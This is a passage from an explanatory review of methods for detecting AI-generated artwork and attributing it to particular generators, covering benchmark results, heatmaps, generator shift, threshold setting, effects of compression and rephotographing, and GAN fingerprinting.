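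| Ukiyo-e | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The average is 0.69 for human works, 0.92 for Latent Diffusion and almost 1 for Stable Diffusion. When the task was only to name the source, accuracy rose to 99.97%. The network therefore got about 3,900 of the 30,000 combinations of style and source wrong but only about nine of the sources, so nearly all its mistakes were in the style alone.

A picture's source is easier to identify than its style because a generator's fingerprint stays much the same across styles. Differences in size and file history may also help. Styles are historical categories that overlap. A landscape can have features of both Realism and Romanticism, but the collection gives it only one label. Because the prompts named only a style, the synthetic pictures probably show a more uniform version of each style than real painters produced. Latent Diffusion's low scores on Impressionism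 and Post-Impressionism suggest that it generated very similar pictures for both.

Rammuni Silva and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. ConvNeXt with ImageNet weights was 84.5% accurate on the 30 classes, 2.4 percentage points below AttentionConvNeXt. The new design also raised F1 for human Realism from 0.449 to 0.499. The team credits the attention module, but AttentionConvNeXt also adds low-level and middle-level features. A version that joined the features without weighting them would show whether squeeze-and-excitation helps.

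The new design made no measurable difference to detection. MobileNetV2, a small network the team trained to run in a web browser, was equally accurate at identifying an image's source, at 99.97%, though less accurate on the 30 classes, at 83.5%. This fits the view in *AI-Generated Images* (2026) that adapting an established image classifier is still the simplest effective approach and that more complex designs usually add little.

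### How far to trust the 99.97%

Rammuni Silva and colleagues had no separate validation set. They trained for 18 epochs and kept the weights from the 15th because those had the lowest loss on the test pictures. They also lowered the learning rate whenever that loss stopped improving. Using the test pictures this way probably changed the measured accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point, judging by the small differences between validation and test scores in Thakur and colleagues' experiment. But the claimed error rate is so low that a small change matters. If the true accuracy were 99.87%, the network would make more than four times as many mistakes as claimed.

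One of the team's results also conflicts with the published scores. On the 50 test pictures from their quiz for people, the network mistook one Stable Diffusion picture for human art. Yet the results table gives an F1 of 1.0000 for Stable Diffusion. With normal rounding, even one missed picture out of 10,000 would lower that to 0.9999. The web application may have processed the picture differently, or the team may have calculated the published scores another way.

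The bigger limitation is that both generators in the test were also in the training data. The 99.97% shows that the network can distinguish the output of two particular generators from one collection of human art when it is trained and tested on the same kinds of picture. The test did not measure the error rate for Midjourney or any newer generator. Rammuni Silva and colleagues tried the network on Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which was made with Midjourney, and it classified the picture as a Romantic work by Stable Diffusion. They counted this as a success because they describe Midjourney as derived from Stable Diffusion. The network correctly identified the picture as synthetic but named the wrong generator, and one picture is little evidence of how it would perform on Midjourney's output in general.

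### Simpler models with hand-picked measurements

In *Detecting AI-generated Artwork*, Li and Stamp (2025) tested whether detection needs a convolutional network. They collected 1,000 human and 1,000 synthetic pictures in each of three styles: Baroque, Cubism and Expressionism. They calculated 39 measurements from each picture, of which 23 described colour, 6 texture, 6 shape, 2 brightness and 2 noise.

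Li and Stamp trained three kinds of model on these measurements. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and converts the total into a probability, like the last layer of a detector. A support vector machine finds the boundary, straight or curved, that leaves the widest gap between classes. A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network that passes the measurements through one or more intermediate layers. They also trained a convolutional network directly on the pixels.

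| Model | Human or synthetic | Six combinations of source and style |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.9283 | 0.7725 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9792 | 0.8142 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.9758 | 0.8208 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9500 | 0.7550 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.9758 as the best result for two classes, but the support vector machine scored 0.9792 after Li and Stamp removed some measurements. The difference is four pictures in a test set of 1,200, so neither model is clearly better. The support vector machine needed just nine measurements to reach 90%.

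The convolutional network started from random weights, had only 4,800 training pictures, and began to overfit (learn details specific to those pictures) after four epochs. Its poor result therefore doesn't mean that hand-picked measurements are generally better. Rammuni Silva and colleagues gained seven percentage points by starting from ImageNet weights, even with about 155,000 training pictures, so a pretrained network would probably have done better here too.

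As with AttentionConvNeXt, most errors confused one human style with another. However, the synthetic Cubist pictures came from the DeepAI image generator and the other synthetic pictures from Latent Diffusion, so a model could recognise synthetic Cubism by its generator instead of its style. Resizing may also have helped the models. Li and Stamp resized every picture to 255 × 255 pixels, which hardly changes a 256-pixel Latent Diffusion picture but greatly shrinks a typical WikiArt scan. That difference could show up in measurements of noise and texture.

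At a 2023 workshop, Bianco and colleagues reported accuracies of 95.8% to 97.6% for three pretrained networks with all feature layers frozen. Their data had a similar problem. They prepared human and synthetic pictures identically, but another team had already shrunk the synthetic ones to 200 × 200 pixels and saved them as JPEGs.

### Other art-specific detectors

Art detectors often do much worse on a collection they weren't trained on. In *ArtUnmasked*, Chidrawar and Bajwa (2026) pretrained a small transformer by hiding some of the frequencies in each picture and having the network restore them. They then trained it on 100,000 WikiArt pictures and 100,000 diffusion pictures. The detector was 93.2% accurate on its own test data but only 75% accurate on AI-ArtBench. A detector that called every picture synthetic would score 67% on the standard AI-ArtBench test split.

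AniXplore, the anime detector, combines a ConvNeXt branch for local texture with a transformer branch for larger structures, and adds frequency information to the input of both. It was trained on more than two million pictures: human drawings, fully generated pictures, and human drawings in which a generator had replaced one area. It was 99.98% accurate on known generators. PSCC, a simpler existing detector, reached 99.89% after the same kind of training.

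Zhu and colleagues also collected 104,627 synthetic pictures from Civitai, made with thousands of models that users had shared. AniXplore caught all of them, while PSCC caught only 6.6%. Near-perfect scores on familiar pictures therefore don't help a builder choose between detectors. AniXplore's perfect score is limited evidence, because the Civitai set contains no human drawings and many of the models behind it belong to the same families as the training generators.

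In *AniPrO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a harder test from the same anime collection, with 5,000 pictures of each kind. They resized the human drawings so that the network could rely less on size. The table shows the share of each group that different judges classified correctly. The human judges were five anime enthusiasts, who saw a tenth of the pictures.

| Judge | Human drawings | Partly generated | Fully generated |
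|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.2% | 65.6% | 98.2% |
| Vision transformer | 83.5% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| Anime enthusiasts | 61.9% | 47.9% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 18.1% | 96.8% |

The convolutional network had the best overall accuracy of the first three, 72.0%, but it called almost half the human drawings synthetic, which would make it unusable for checking artists' work. These errors had less effect on overall accuracy because two-thirds of the pictures were wholly or partly synthetic. Liu and colleagues think that flat colour and deliberate distortion, which are normal in anime, can look like a generator's mistakes.

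Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model that the team hadn't trained for this task, did far better on human drawings and nearly as well on fully generated pictures, but it missed most of the partly generated ones. Liu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 80.7%, but with three groups of equal size, the rates in the table average 71.2%.

The gap between AniXplore's 99.98% and the plain convolutional network's 72.0% is hard to interpret. AniXplore had far more training pictures and a more elaborate design, but it may also have benefited from differences in picture size that Liu and colleagues tried to reduce. Running AniXplore on the resized pictures would help separate these explanations.

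### What heatmaps can and cannot prove

A heatmap colours the areas of a picture that most influenced a network's score. The most common method, Grad-CAM, usually works with the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. It first measures how much the total z would change if the values in each map rose slightly, and averages this over the map to get the map's weight. It then combines the maps:

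heat at a position = max(0, Σ weight of map × value of map at that position)

If two maps have weights of 0.4 and −0.1 and values of 3 and 5 at some position, the heat there is 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. The program enlarges the resulting heat map and lays it over the picture. For a 224-pixel picture, ConvNeXt's last maps have only 7 × 7 positions, so the smooth outline of a coloured area comes from the enlargement and can't identify a particular brushstroke.

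Thakur and colleagues made heatmaps for the synthetic pictures that their ConvNeXt detector correctly classified with the most confidence. In portraits and similar works, the heatmaps were strongest around faces, necks and the outlines of the upper body. The researchers also mapped the evidence in a synthetic picture that the detector had missed. The evidence for "human" was mainly on a dog and the foreground around it, while the weak evidence for "synthetic" was near the bottom of the picture.

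A heatmap may highlight a face that has no flaw. The network may be responding to a texture that also occurs elsewhere, or to a subject that was more common among the synthetic training pictures. The cause may also be nearly invisible, like the changes that Asperti used to shift the CLIP embeddings of paintings.

A heatmap can also look convincing when the network classifies a picture wrongly. Bianco and colleagues found that their networks often highlighted odd colours or irregular lines in both the pictures they classified correctly and those they got wrong. In the misclassified pictures, ageing or an artist's inaccurate line may have caused these features.

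The only way to find out whether part of an image caused a network's classification is to change that part. AttentionConvNeXt misclassified a Stable Diffusion picture as human art. The heatmap highlighted some Japanese-like lettering in the picture, and Rammuni Silva and colleagues concluded that the letters had caused the error. They could have tested this by painting over the letters and checking whether the classification changed, then painting over an equally large area elsewhere for comparison.

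ArtBrain's heatmaps need particular care because they show the three most likely classes in different colours. The colours are useful for comparing styles. On the *Mona Lisa*, which the network classified as a human Renaissance work with 85% confidence, the map also marked a few areas as Baroque. But if all three classes are human styles, the colours only help explain the choice of style, not why the network classified the painting as human. The method also makes weak responses more visible, so a bright area isn't necessarily strong evidence.

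Finding the synthetic part of a mixed work requires a network trained on pictures with the generated areas marked. The network maps the areas it classifies as generated, and researchers can score this map against the true areas, which they can't do with an ordinary heatmap. AniXplore produces such maps, and their pixel-level F1 score was 0.97 on known generators. When it was trained only on Stable Diffusion pictures, the score fell to 0.18 on SDXL and 0.03 on FLUX, so the maps are reliable only for generators similar to those in the training data.

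## Testing the detector on newer generators and altered pictures

A detector that makes almost no mistakes on familiar generators can miss around half the pictures from a newer one, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Ordinary handling, such as compressing a file or photographing a print, can also remove the traces that a detector measures.

### Five detectors tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5

The August 2026 study by Thakur and colleagues is the clearest test of generator shift on art. They trained five detectors, each a frozen backbone with one trained layer, on human art and on pictures from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested them on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and on the 10,000 human works that the prompts came from. They kept each detector's threshold, between 0.50 and 0.58, as chosen on the older pictures. The test simulates a website that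 installs a detector and later receives pictures from a newer generator.

In the table, "before" means the test on the two older generators and "after" means the test on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Backbone | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | False negative rate before | False negative rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
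| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 43.2% | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 2.7% | 44.4% | 2.71% | 2.70% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 71.6% | 5.2% | 52.6% | 4.35% | 4.33% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 71.2% | 3.8% | 53.8% | 3.50% | 3.70% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 7.1% | 58.1% | 7.68% | 8.17% |

CLIP was the best detector in both tests. It missed about 60 of the 20,000 older synthetic pictures, but 4,324 of the 10,000 new ones. It wrongly flagged only 32 of 10,000 human works in the first test and 19 of 10,000 in the second.

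The false positive rates stayed steady, but the human works in both tests came from ArtBench-10, like those in training. Only the synthetic pictures changed, so the study doesn't show how often these detectors would mistake another museum's scans or a contemporary digital painting for AI-generated art.

High accuracy on familiar generators also did not reliably predict how much accuracy a detector would lose. ResNet-50 beat EfficientNet-B0 by about one percentage point before the change and was slightly behind it afterwards. ConvNeXt lost 20.8 points of balanced accuracy, slightly less than CLIP's 21.4.

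Part of the drop may come from losing the subject shortcut in AI-ArtBench rather than from the new generator. The study also covers only one new generator and only frozen backbones. Thakur and colleagues suggest testing whether training the backbone further would help.

### Why the ranking survives when the threshold fails

CLIP's AUC was 0.966 on the new pictures, compared with 0.9999 on the older ones. When a new synthetic picture was paired with a human work, the synthetic one still scored higher about 96.6% of the time. The threshold failed because the new pictures' scores were more spread out and generally lower than those of the older synthetic pictures, and 43% of them fell below 0.50.

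A lower threshold would therefore catch more of them. The AUC also limits how high the error rate can be at the best threshold. At some threshold, the false positive and false negative rates both equal the same value, e. Every missed synthetic picture scores below every wrongly flagged human work, so at least e × e of all synthetic-human pairs are in the wrong order. Only 3.4% of the pairs are, so e can be no more than √0.034, or about 18.5%. Balanced accuracy at that threshold would be at least 81.5%, and probably higher, compared with 78.3% at a threshold of 0.50.

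But a lower threshold would also flag more human artists' work as AI-generated. A false positive rate anywhere near 18% would be unacceptable for checking competition entries, and Thakur and colleagues don't give the error rates at lower thresholds. A new threshold would also help the weaker detectors much less. ResNet-18's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.796, so it had also become worse at scoring AI images above human ones.

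### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold for a chosen false positive rate, a builder needs only human works, provided that they were not in the training data and resemble the works the detector will check. Mu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, do this with photographs. They sort the scores of n authentic images from lowest to highest and use the score at this position as the threshold:

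position = (n + 1) × (1 − target false positive rate), rounded up

With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, the position is 5,001 × 0.95 = 4,750.95, which rounds up to 4,751. A stricter target requires more images. At 0.1%, the formula works only with at least 999 images, because with fewer the position is past the end of the list.

The target false positive rate holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. At the fixed threshold, the rate was 2.15% on photographs from LSUN, 3.96% on MS COCO and 7.90% on ImageNet, the three collections that supplied the authentic images. On Open Images, which the team had held back, it was 9.05%. Setting the threshold on museum scans and then using it on anime would be a similar mistake.

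The builder also needs labelled pictures from the new generator to measure how many the detector still misses. With 200 of them, a measured false negative rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to reveal a failure as large as CLIP's.

### Differences between art styles

Synthetic Realist pictures were the hardest to detect after the change of generator. On average, the five detectors caught 33.7% of them. They caught less than 44% in Romanticism, Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, and 75.8% in ukiyo-e.

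Thakur and colleagues think ukiyo-e was easiest because its flat colours and bold outlines stay distinctive in the generator's output, but a better explanation may be that the generator imitated the style poorly. The team compared the synthetic and human pictures in each style using kernel inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are by their embeddings. The distance was 0.067 for ukiyo-e and between 0.018 and 0.027 for the other nine styles. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was apparently much worse at ukiyo-e than at the other styles, so ukiyo-e could stop being the easiest if a generator imitated it better.

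Different styles were difficult on the new pictures. Surrealism had been the most difficult style for both CLIP and ConvNeXt, but it was now CLIP's second-best, with a balanced accuracy of 83.7%. On Art Nouveau, ConvNeXt reached 84.0% and CLIP only 70.9%. The two detectors evidently make different mistakes, so combining them might catch some of the missed pictures.

### Remedies for unseen generators

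Four systems from 2026 use different remedies. ACEF (Li and colleagues) combines two detectors trained on different kinds of synthetic copy. PROBE (Cao, Tu and colleagues, *Where Detectors Fail*) adds training pictures that are difficult for the detector to classify. PE-SMP (Guo, Wang and colleagues, *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*) uses a stronger pretrained network and a new final classifier. RACE (Mu and colleagues) trains only on authentic photographs.

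The table shows what each remedy added. The last column is for Chameleon, one of the benchmarks most relevant to art.

| Change | Average result | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| From one kind of synthetic copy (DDA) to two (ACEF), both with DINOv3-H+ | 94.7% to 96.1% on 11 benchmarks | 93.3% to 93.5% |
| Adding difficult examples to a DINOv2 detector (PROBE) | 87.4% to 93.9% on 7 benchmarks | 77.0% to 86.6% |
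| From CLIP to Perception Encoder, both with a simple linear classifier | 67.6% to 88.1% on 7 benchmarks | Not listed separately |
| From the linear classifier to PE-SMP's, both with Perception Encoder | 88.1% to 97.2% on 7 benchmarks | 96.1% with PE-SMP |
| From DDA to training on authentic images alone (RACE) | AUC 0.955 to 0.966 on 6 benchmarks | Not tested |

Readers can't use these rows to rank the systems, because the benchmarks and training pictures differ. Most of the test images are photographs or general images. The exceptions are Chameleon and CommunityAI, which include art because they draw on online creative communities. WildRF, SocialRF and SynthWildX contain many kinds of social media images. The results for these collections combine art with everything else, so none of them gives a false positive rate for work by painters or illustrators.

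### More varied and more difficult training pictures

Adding a second kind of training trace helped less than changing the pretrained network. Li and colleagues found that DDA alone improved from 90.7% to 94.7% when they replaced DINOv2 with the largest DINOv3 model they tried. Adding ACEF's second kind of copy raised the score by 1.2 to 2.6 points, depending on the network. With a smaller DINOv3 model, ACEF scored 87.9% on Chameleon, below DDA's 90.8%.

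ACEF improved accuracy most on GAN pictures. With DINOv2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 89.8% on these, but only from 90.0% to 92.2% on diffusion pictures. GANs now produce little of the art that people need to check, so the benefit for art is probably closer to the gain on diffusion pictures.

PROBE looks for gaps in a detector's training data by adjusting a generator so that its pictures are harder for the current detector to classify, while limiting how much their appearance changes. Cao and colleagues then retrain the detector on real images, ordinary synthetic images and the difficult ones. The difficulty of the pictures matters more than their number. On five benchmarks, adding more ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised a ResNet-50 detector's accuracy by 4.6 points, while adding difficult ones raised it by 13.1. The first round of adjusting and retraining gave most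 of the benefit, and the second and third added 1.3 and 0.7 points.

Taking the difficult pictures from more generators also helped. With the total number of these pictures held constant, average accuracy was 78.1% with one generator, 78.9% with two and 80.2% with three. A more modern generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, was no better as the only source, with an accuracy of 76.2%.

Despite these averages, the ResNet-50 detector was still no better than guessing on Firefly (46.9%) and BigGAN (49.4%) after PROBE training. The much stronger DINOv2 detector rose from 49.3% to only 66.8% on FLUX, a serious weakness because many people use FLUX to make illustrations. Anyone choosing a detector for art therefore needs results for each generator.

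Cao and colleagues also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapted for greater realism. Most detectors did well on the original version and much worse on the adapted one, even with the same prompts, random seeds and settings. Generator shift can therefore occur without a new architecture, which matters for art because users share thousands of adapted models.

### Better pretrained features

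Guo and colleagues trained all their main detectors on pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the same simple classifier, CLIP averaged 67.6% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the largest Perception Encoder, a recent network trained to produce general-purpose image embeddings.

Perception Encoder, which scored 88.1%, had the opposite threshold problem from the one in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test. The detector missed only 1.2% of synthetic images but wrongly flagged 22.7% of real ones. It still ranked synthetic images above real ones very well, with an average precision of 0.990, so a higher threshold would probably have corrected much of the error. A large DINOv3 model wrongly flagged 67.7% of real images despite an average precision of 0.945. On unfamiliar images, a fixed threshold can therefore either miss synthetic images or flag too many real ones.

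PE-SMP replaces the single dividing line with comparisons that depend on the subject. It groups the training images into 16 visual contexts and learns two reference points for each, one real and one synthetic. It then compares the angles between the picture's embedding and these points:

score = Σ weight of context × (angle to real point − angle to synthetic point)

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for contexts that resemble the picture. Suppose one context has a weight of 0.7 and angles of 50° and 44°, and another has a weight of 0.3 and angles of 48° and 50°. The score is 0.7 × (50 − 44) + 0.3 × (48 − 50) = 3.6, which is above zero, so the detector classifies the picture as synthetic.

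With this classifier, the false positive rate fell from 22.7% to 3.6%, while the false negative rate rose only from 1.2% to about 2%. Accuracy was 96.1% on Chameleon, 96.7% on CommunityAI, and 96.0% on AIGI-Now, which covers nine recent commercial and open generators.

PE-SMP's accuracy on Chameleon depends heavily on its settings. Using 64 contexts instead of 16 lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 73.9%, while average precision hardly changed (0.995 to 0.992). The detector still ranked the pictures almost as well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place, as with CLIP. A builder could keep the Perception Encoder features and reset the cut-off using human art. The published settings were the best of those tried on Chameleon. If the team used those results to choose them, 96.1% is an optimistic estimate for a new collection.

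### Training on authentic images alone

A detector trained without synthetic pictures can't become dependent on particular generators. RACE scores an image on three properties:

- **Distance from known photographs.** It finds the 16 closest of 5,000 authentic photographs, using embeddings, and averages their distances from the image.
- **Sensitivity to noise.** It adds very faint noise and measures how far the image's embedding moves.
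- **Unusual local traces.** A small network learns to reconstruct statistics of the fine noise in authentic photographs. A large error suggests that the noise in the image is unusual.

On QwenImageBench, which contains pictures from newer generators, RACE had an AUC of 0.953 and DDA had 0.813. On the older GenImage collection, DDA did better, with 0.998 to RACE's 0.936. Excluding synthetic pictures from training doesn't by itself make a detector accurate. Mu and colleagues tested two other methods that also train without synthetic pictures, ConV and RealStats, and their average AUCs were only 0.725 and 0.558.

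This approach is the hardest of the four to transfer to art. Photographs share features because cameras produce them in similar ways, whereas scanned watercolours, photographed oil paintings and tablet drawings are made by different processes. RACE as published would probably treat many digital paintings as synthetic because they don't resemble photographs. An art version would need large reference collections for each medium, and it could still mistake genuine work in an unfamiliar style for synthetic work.

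For art, the most promising of these remedies is a strong pretrained network whose threshold is reset using human works. Adding difficult examples from several generators is also sensible. Running all four systems on the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures and their matching human works would test this better than the existing benchmarks do.

### What ordinary alterations remove

People rarely check a generator's original file. The table lists common alterations and their likely effects on detection. Most entries are inferences from how the detection methods work, because experiments cover only some of these cases.

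| Alteration | Evidence it removes or weakens | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Faint high-frequency traces and the exact match with a decoder | Larger textures, overall look, design |
| Resizing | The finest detail, the spacing of regular patterns, the match with a decoder | Larger textures, overall look, design |
| Screenshot | Information stored in the file about its origin | Most pixel traces, if the screen shows the picture at full size |
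| Photograph of a print or screen | File information and most fine pixel traces | Composition, mistakes in drawing, perhaps larger textures |
| AI enlargement | The original generator's fine traces | Composition and larger forms |
| Partial AI filling | The strength of the overall score, because most of the picture is human-made | Traces inside the filled area |
| Overpainting | Traces under the new paint | Traces in uncovered areas, design |
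| Copying by hand | All pixel traces and file information | Design, and any sketches or source image |

People can also alter a picture to avoid detection, so tests that cover only ordinary handling probably underestimate how often the detector is wrong in disputed cases.

### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely, which damages frequency traces and adds its own pattern. Recent detectors that use large pretrained networks tolerate this fairly well. On GenImage, PE-SMP's accuracy fell from 98.6% on unaltered images to 93.2% at JPEG quality 50, which is heavy compression. The next-best detector Guo and colleagues tested scored 70.8%. With strong blurring, PE-SMP scored 85.9% and the next-best detector scored 73.7%.

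Cao and colleagues report similar results for PROBE with DINOv2. Its balanced accuracy stayed above 90% at JPEG quality 65, after moderate blurring and after halving the image's width and height. NPR, another detector, was much less accurate after blurring and resizing, which is expected because both operations change the relationships between neighbouring pixels that it measures.

A detector that does well on clean images can do much worse on compressed ones. In a test by Mu and colleagues, the detector IAPL had nearly perfect average precision on clean images but only about 0.67 at JPEG quality 50. Another detector, RACE, scored lower than IAPL on clean images but still had about 0.90 at JPEG quality 50.

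All these tests used photographs or general images. Results may differ for flat-coloured illustrations, because JPEG compression leaves visible ripples beside hard outlines. Thakur and colleagues' detectors should be less sensitive to mild resizing than most, since they shrink every picture to 224 pixels.

### Screenshots and photographs of pictures

A screenshot is a new file, so it lacks the original's metadata and provenance record, the signed information about how the picture was made or edited. A screenshot taken at full size can copy the pixels almost exactly, so a pixel-based detector may still work. If the browser has shrunk the picture to fit the window, the screenshot has the same effect as resizing. Someone checking a screenshot should therefore ask for the original file before relying on a low score.

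Photographing a print or a screen changes the picture much more. The lens blurs fine detail, the sensor adds noise, and the phone sharpens and compresses the result. A print can add halftone dots and paper texture, and a screen can add its own pixel grid.

Rephotographing a picture can also change the prediction for human art. In ArtBrain, Rammuni Silva and colleagues report that the network's prediction for *Starry Night* flipped when the painting was rephotographed, although the two images looked almost identical to a person. A proper test would photograph several hundred human and synthetic works in the same way and measure how often the detector labels human work as synthetic and synthetic work as human.

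Photographs of synthetic pictures are a particular problem for detectors like RACE because the camera adds real sensor noise, which these detectors use as one sign of authenticity. A "human-made" result for a photograph of a print may therefore apply only to the photograph, not to the picture in it.

### AI enlargement

AI enlargement leaves traces of a neural network on pictures that people made. One part of the UniversalFakeDetect benchmark tests detectors on real images that a network called SAN has enlarged, and counts the enlarged images as synthetic. NPR had a balanced accuracy of 98.6%, so it labeled at least 97% of the enlarged images synthetic. PE-SMP scored 67.1%, which means it flagged about a third of the enlarged images if it made no mistakes on the untouched ones.

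Guo and colleagues treat this as a weakness of PE-SMP, but for art it is closer to a strength, because a person's painting is still human-made after AI enlarges it. A detector with NPR's score would wrongly flag almost every artist who used such an upscaler. When choosing an art detector by its benchmark score, it helps to check how the benchmark labels enlarged images, since a higher score may mean more false positives.

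Enlargement should matter less for detection when the original picture is synthetic, because the upscaler adds traces of its own. It is a bigger problem for identifying the generator, because the upscaler replaces the generator's fine traces.

### Partial AI filling

A detector that averages evidence over a whole picture can easily miss a small synthetic area. If a generator filled in a tenth of the picture, and a feature map has a value of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, the map's average is only 0.1, so the embedding barely shows the generator's traces.

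In AniPrO, Liu and colleagues tested classifiers and anime enthusiasts on anime pictures, including synthetic ones from FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion and SDXL. Every classifier caught a smaller share of the partly generated pictures than of the fully generated ones, as did the enthusiasts. One classifier, which the team trained on another AI model's ratings of each picture, caught 77.8% of the partly generated pictures but classified only 29.1% of the human drawings correctly.

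The team then gave vision-language models both the picture and a structured description of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions and scored five qualities: lighting and texture, fine details, spatial structure, line quality, and signs of deliberate control by an artist. The table shows the share of each group that two models classified correctly.

| Model and input | Human drawings | Partly generated | Fully generated |
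|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, picture only | 98.6% | 18.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, picture and description | 93.8% | 50.1% | 97.0% |
| GLM-4.5V, picture only | 81.7% | 29.6% | 69.7% |
| GLM-4.5V, description only | 63.0% | 52.2% | 83.8% |
| GLM-4.5V, picture and description | 58.4% | 65.7% | 96.7% |

The descriptions raised the share of partly generated pictures that Gemini caught by 32 percentage points, although its false positive rate also rose, from 1.4% to 6.2%. GLM-4.5V's improvement is less convincing. Its false positive rate rose from 18.3% to 41.6%, so much of the gain may come from calling more pictures synthetic, whether or not they were.

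The description of line quality was especially useful for finding filled areas. Without it, GLM-4.5V caught 55.6% of the partly generated pictures instead of 65.7%. Leaving out the part about deliberate control mostly affected human artists' drawings, and the share classified correctly fell from 58.4% to 43.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that judging an artist's intentions helps separate deliberate distortion from a generator's mistakes.

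Training on partly synthetic pictures also helps. Li and colleagues make them by copying an area from a synthetic copy into the original:

mixed picture = mask × synthetic copy + (1 − mask) × original

The mask is 1 inside the chosen area and 0 outside it. On BR-GEN, a benchmark of partly filled images, ACEF averaged 93.7% and DDA 86.6%, both using the same DINOv3 network. Both detectors examine only the centre of an image, and the team checked that the filled area was still visible after cropping. In ordinary use, a generated sky along the top of a painting could be cropped out. Running the detector on overlapping sections would avoid this, but each extra section adds another chance of a false positive, so the threshold would have to be higher.

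### Overpainting and copies made by hand

Digital overpainting replaces the generator's pixels only where the artist paints. Light retouching should therefore leave most of the evidence, which fits the Chicago study's finding that people and detectors rated overpainted pictures much like untouched ones. As the artist covers more of the surface, the picture becomes more like a human work with a few areas filled in by a generator, so detectors are likely to miss it. Painting on a physical print replaces all of the original pixels, because any digital image of the result is a scan or a photograph.

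Some artists copy a whole AI-generated picture by hand. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* (4 December 2026) describes people who generate images, music or designs with AI and then hire professionals to remake them. One company, Art & See, offers this service for pictures. Some customers are happy with the AI version but want a person to have worked on it. The article compares this with "human washing", in which brands exploit the appeal of human craft and sometimes hide their own use of AI. It gives no figures for how common such commissions are.

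Copying by hand also removes some of the evidence that experts look for. A real watercolour can't contain physically impossible paint effects, and a competent painter will probably correct a bad hand or a mismatched reflection. Meaningless ornament and odd architecture are more likely to survive, because the painter may copy them unchanged. These are only hints, so a competition that bans AI-generated designs has to ask the artist for the source material.

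## Identifying the generator from a known list

If the generator is on a known list, a small classifier can usually identify it. One recent method correctly attributed 98.9% of pictures from a list of 25 generators. Most of its mistakes were between closely related generators, such as two versions of Stable Diffusion. But nearly all the evidence comes from realistic images, and the few tests on art covered only a handful of generators or different versions of one generator.

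### Why attribution needs different evidence from detection

Attribution requires a trace that stays the same across one generator's pictures and differs from the traces of the other generators on the list. The trace can also occur in human art, whereas detection depends on something that synthetic pictures share and human works lack. Suppose that some measure of texture is always close to 5 in pictures from generator A and close to 9 in pictures from generator B, but ranges from 2 to 12 in human works. It would separate A from B perfectly but be useless for detection, because human works can also score 5 or 9.

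*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) argues that visible evidence for detection becomes less reliable as generators improve, but attribution can use traces that aren't visible. A closed-set classifier also doesn't have to work on generators outside its training data. The next section covers pictures from other generators.

### Fingerprints of GANs and early text-to-image models

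The search for generator fingerprints began with an analogy to cameras. Small manufacturing differences in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every photograph it takes. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for an equivalent in GANs. They ran each picture through a filter that removes noise and kept what the filter had taken out:

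residual = picture − denoised picture

Averaging the residuals of 512 pictures from one GAN cancelled most of the subject matter and left a stable, repeating pattern, the GAN's fingerprint. The team attributed each new picture to the source whose fingerprint best matched its residual. This was right 90.3% of the time across 20 sets of GAN pictures and two cameras. Four of the GANs turned photographs into imitations of Monet, Cézanne, van Gogh or ukiyo-e prints. These four had the same architecture, but the method attributed their pictures almost perfectly, so training on different pictures was enough to produce different fingerprints. The method did worst on two sets of pictures that came from a single network with shared weights.

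*Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (Yu, Davis and Fritz, 2018) replaced the averaging with a trained convolutional network. The network was 99.4% accurate on real faces and faces from four GANs, compared with 86.6% for Marra and colleagues' method. Yu and colleagues then trained ten copies of one GAN that differed only in their random starting weights. The network still identified the right copy, or recognised a real face, 99.1% of the time. A fingerprint can therefore be specific to a particular set of trained weights, not just to an architecture.

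JPEG compression disrupted these fingerprints, lowering accuracy on the ten copies to 8.8%, no better than guessing. Adding compressed pictures to the training data brought it back up to 88.0%.

*DE-FAKE* (Sha, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended attribution to text-to-image generators. (The Chicago study tested the detector from the same project.) With four generators, accuracy was 81.5% from the picture alone, 88.0% with the picture and its prompt, and 85.0% with the picture and a caption generated from it. The Stable Diffusion pictures were 512 pixels wide and the rest were 256, so size may have helped the classifier.

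### Choosing between twelve generators and real images

*Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2025) used a longer list with several closely related generators. The 13 classes were real photographs and 12 generators, including DALL-E 2 and 3, Midjourney 5.2 and 6, and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time. The table shows accuracy from the image alone.

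| Network | Pretrained weights frozen | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientFormer, a small transformer | Not applicable | 90.0% |
| CLIP | 70.2% | 95.3% |
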